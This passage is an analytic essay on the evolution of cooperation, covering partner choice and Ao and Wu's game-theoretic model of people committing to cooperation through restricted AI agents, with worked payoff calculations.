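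The effect can also reinforce itself. *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008) describes a feedback in which choosier partners favour more cooperative people, and more cooperation in turn favours being choosy. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2023) found that contributions fell over time when the researchers assigned partners, but did not fall on average when people could choose them. With partner choice, cooperation rose in the five groups recruited online but fell in the 16 recruited through Leiden University.

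These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which students who had never cooperated were more likely than frequent cooperators to attract several partners. The results probably differ because those students had to judge one another by impressions, while Hardy and Van Vugt's participants could see what others had contributed. People favor partners with a record of generosity, which someone without a conscience can also acquire.

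Partner choice may reduce cooperation that nobody sees. In the model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025), people sometimes help a partner in secret because they benefit from the partner's survival. If they can easily find a new partner, they have less to lose by not helping the current one. People with a conscience might still help in secret, but this wouldn't make others more likely to choose them as partners.

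Free choice of partners does not protect every kind of altruist. One kind gives a fixed weight to her own payoff and the rest to the pair's total. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* shows that for any such weighting, there is some game in which a rival type does better.

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, found that when people were free to stay out of particular prisoner's dilemmas, those who intended to cooperate did better relative to those who intended to defect. The cooperators were no good at avoiding defectors, but they were more willing to play, so they met one another more often. This advantage requires neither a public record nor skill at judging character.

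For example, suppose half the population are cooperators who are always willing to play, while defectors are willing only one time in ten. If either partner stays out, both get 2. Cooperators then earn 2.4 on average and defectors about 2.1. Cooperators lose their advantage if defectors are willing to play more than about 21 per cent of the time. A maximiser who knew how many cooperators there were would always play and earn about 3.5. The advantage therefore depends on defectors staying out even when they would earn more by playing, perhaps because they expect others to behave as they do.

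Outside the laboratory, generous people seem to do well. *Generosity pays* (Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2018) found that prosocial people tended to have higher incomes and more children than selfish people, both in one-time surveys and in surveys that followed people over time. Most people expected the selfish to have higher incomes. The surveys do not establish that generosity caused the difference, and they don't distinguish people who cooperate only when watched from people who also cooperate in secret. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that moral conduct is usually a large material disadvantage.

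### A commitment that selfish people can exploit

Partner choice can compensate moral agents only if others can choose or avoid them. In Ao and Wu's model, partners meet at random and have to play. Each person acts through either an AI that can only cooperate or one that lets its user choose, and the partner can see which kind it is. Unlike Samaritan machines, these AIs are not extra players in the population.

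Let m now be the share of conditional cooperators, who get an extra satisfaction of 3 from mutual cooperation. Without the restricted AI, they can cooperate only if m is at least one half. To see how the AI changes this, consider what a conditional cooperator gains or loses by binding herself to cooperate, which depends on her partner:

- A conditional cooperator who has stayed free would otherwise defect, but now cooperates. The outcome is worth 6 to her instead of 1, a gain of 5.
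- A selfish partner defects in either case. She gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1.
- With a partner who is also bound, she would cooperate anyway, so nothing changes.

If a share q of conditional cooperators have already bound themselves, her average gain from doing the same is

5m(1 − q) − (1 − m).

When q is zero, this is positive if m is above one sixth, so the restricted AI makes some cooperation possible with a third as many conditional cooperators as before.

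If conditional cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population, the first one to bind herself gains 1.4. The gain shrinks as more of them do so, because fewer unbound conditional cooperators remain for the next one to win over. It reaches zero when 70 per cent of them are bound, and the rest then have no reason to bind themselves.

Selfish people never bind themselves. A selfish person who did would also win over the free conditional cooperators, but he would lose the chance to exploit bound partners and could be exploited himself. At m = 0.4, he would earn 1.2 instead of 2.12. The restricted AI raises cooperation from zero to about 31 per cent of all moves, all of them by conditional cooperators. It lets them act on a moral preference they already had, but it does not make anyone else cooperate.

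### When everyone gains but the selfish gain more

Ao and Wu's formulas give the following average material payoffs. Without the restricted AI, everyone would earn 1 at each of these shares.

| Conditional cooperators (m) | Share of them who bind themselves | Bound users earn | All conditional cooperators earn | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.20 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
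| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At m = 0.4, the AI makes every group better off, including the people who bind themselves. But selfish people gain 1.12 while conditional cooperators gain only 0.31 on average, so selection favours the selfish. Under the replicator equation, conditional cooperators would fall from 40 to 29 per cent of the population in one generation, then to 22 and 18 per cent in the next two. Over the same three generations, the population's average payoff would fall from 1.80 to 1.45, 1.19 and 1.05.

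As m declines, not everyone continues to gain. Once m drops below one third, bound users earn less than the 1 they would have earned if the AI had never existed. Below about 23 per cent, so do conditional cooperators as a whole. They still bind themselves because, counting the satisfaction of mutual cooperation, the average outcome is worth 6m to each of them, which is more than 1 as long as m is above one sixth.

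Once the share of conditional cooperators falls to one sixth, nobody binds himself any longer and everyone earns 1 again. Earnings rose temporarily, but the population now has far fewer conditional cooperators than it would have had without the AI. Without it, a share that started at 40 per cent would have stayed there, and one that started above one half would not have fallen below one half.

### Hidden or unreliable commitments

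Ao and Wu also consider what happens if a partner can only sometimes see which AI a person uses. They point out that AI agents can already publish descriptions of their provider, version and capabilities, but that these descriptions do not certify what an agent will refuse to do.

A commitment that the partner can't see exposes its user to exploitation without getting anyone to cooperate. With these payoffs, if partners see the commitment with probability v > 1/3, conditional cooperators stop binding themselves once m falls to 1/(6v). If partners see it half the time, m stops falling at one third, instead of at one sixth under full visibility. At m = 0.4, only a third of conditional cooperators would then bind themselves, compared with 70 per cent under full visibility. Poor visibility therefore preserves more conditional cooperators because it gives them less reason to act on their preference.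 Ao and Wu did not work out every outcome for lower visibility, but selfish people would still earn at least as much as conditional cooperators.

Occasional failures of the restriction have the opposite effect. Suppose the restricted AI sometimes leaves its user free to defect, and the partner knows how often this happens but not when. If failures are rare, free conditional cooperators still cooperate with someone who uses this AI. When the restriction fails, the user can avoid being exploited by a selfish partner. She may even be able to exploit a free partner who cooperates because she appears committed.

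Conditional cooperators then find it more attractive to bind themselves, so they continue to do so when they are rarer. If the failure rate e is below one third, their share stops falling at (1 − e)/(6 − 2e), which is one seventh when one commitment in five fails. A slightly unreliable commitment therefore leaves fewer conditional cooperators in the long run than a perfect one.

### A right to refuse

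The third extension lets people refuse to play after seeing their partner's AI. If either refuses, both get a fixed payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everybody uses the restricted AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people use it, because otherwise nobody would play with them. Everyone earns 3, so selection no longer favours selfish people.

A population of maximisers could sustain the same arrangement without any moral agents, because each would earn 3 by binding himself and less by staying free. The incentive comes from the commitment and the threat of refusal, as it came from compensation in the agreements between maximisers.

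The right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome either. If refusal gives a payoff of 0.5, the original equilibrium remains, because a bound conditional cooperator gets more than 0.5 even from playing with a free partner. In another possible equilibrium, all conditional cooperators bind themselves and play only with one another, while selfish people stay free and play among themselves. This is possible when conditional cooperators make up between one twelfth and one sixth of the population, below the point at which the decline stopped before. At 10 per cent, they earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95, because conditional cooperators rarely find a partner they will accept.

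A better alternative to playing does not necessarily solve the problem. If refusing to play yields 2 and m is 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which a quarter of conditional cooperators bind themselves and accept every partner. These bound cooperators earn 1.2 on average, less than the 2 they would get by refusing everyone, while selfish people earn 2.3. The bound cooperators still accept every partner because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them.

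Conditional cooperators never earn more than selfish people in any of these equilibria, because a selfish person can always choose the same AI and accept the same partners, then defect whenever he is free to. The right to refuse can stop the decline of conditional cooperators but cannot reverse it.

### Assumptions behind the decline

The decline depends first on the restricted AI having to cooperate even with a partner who is still free to defect. If an AI instead cooperated only with partners using the same AI, its users would earn 3 from one another and 1 from others, while a person without it would always earn 1. Selfish people would then have a reason to adopt it too. Ao and Wu mention the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs able to inspect one another can sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma.

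The strength of people's moral feelings also matters. If mutual cooperation brought conditional cooperators an extra satisfaction of 7 instead of 3, they would bind themselves whenever they made up more than a tenth of the population. Selection would then keep reducing their share until it fell to a tenth. People who care more about cooperation accept a higher risk of exploitation, so the restricted AI causes a larger lasting drop in their numbers.

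Ao and Wu follow the indirect evolutionary approach and assume random matching, so conditional cooperators cannot make up for their material losses through moral satisfaction or by meeting their own kind more often. Under these assumptions, any process that makes the higher-earning type more common will reach the same endpoint, but may take a long time to get there. If everyone also earned 10 from the rest of life, the first step under the replicator equation would reduce the share of conditional cooperators only from 40 to 38 per cent. Their share might not fall at all if parents and schools kept teaching conditional cooperation regardless of how much it earned.
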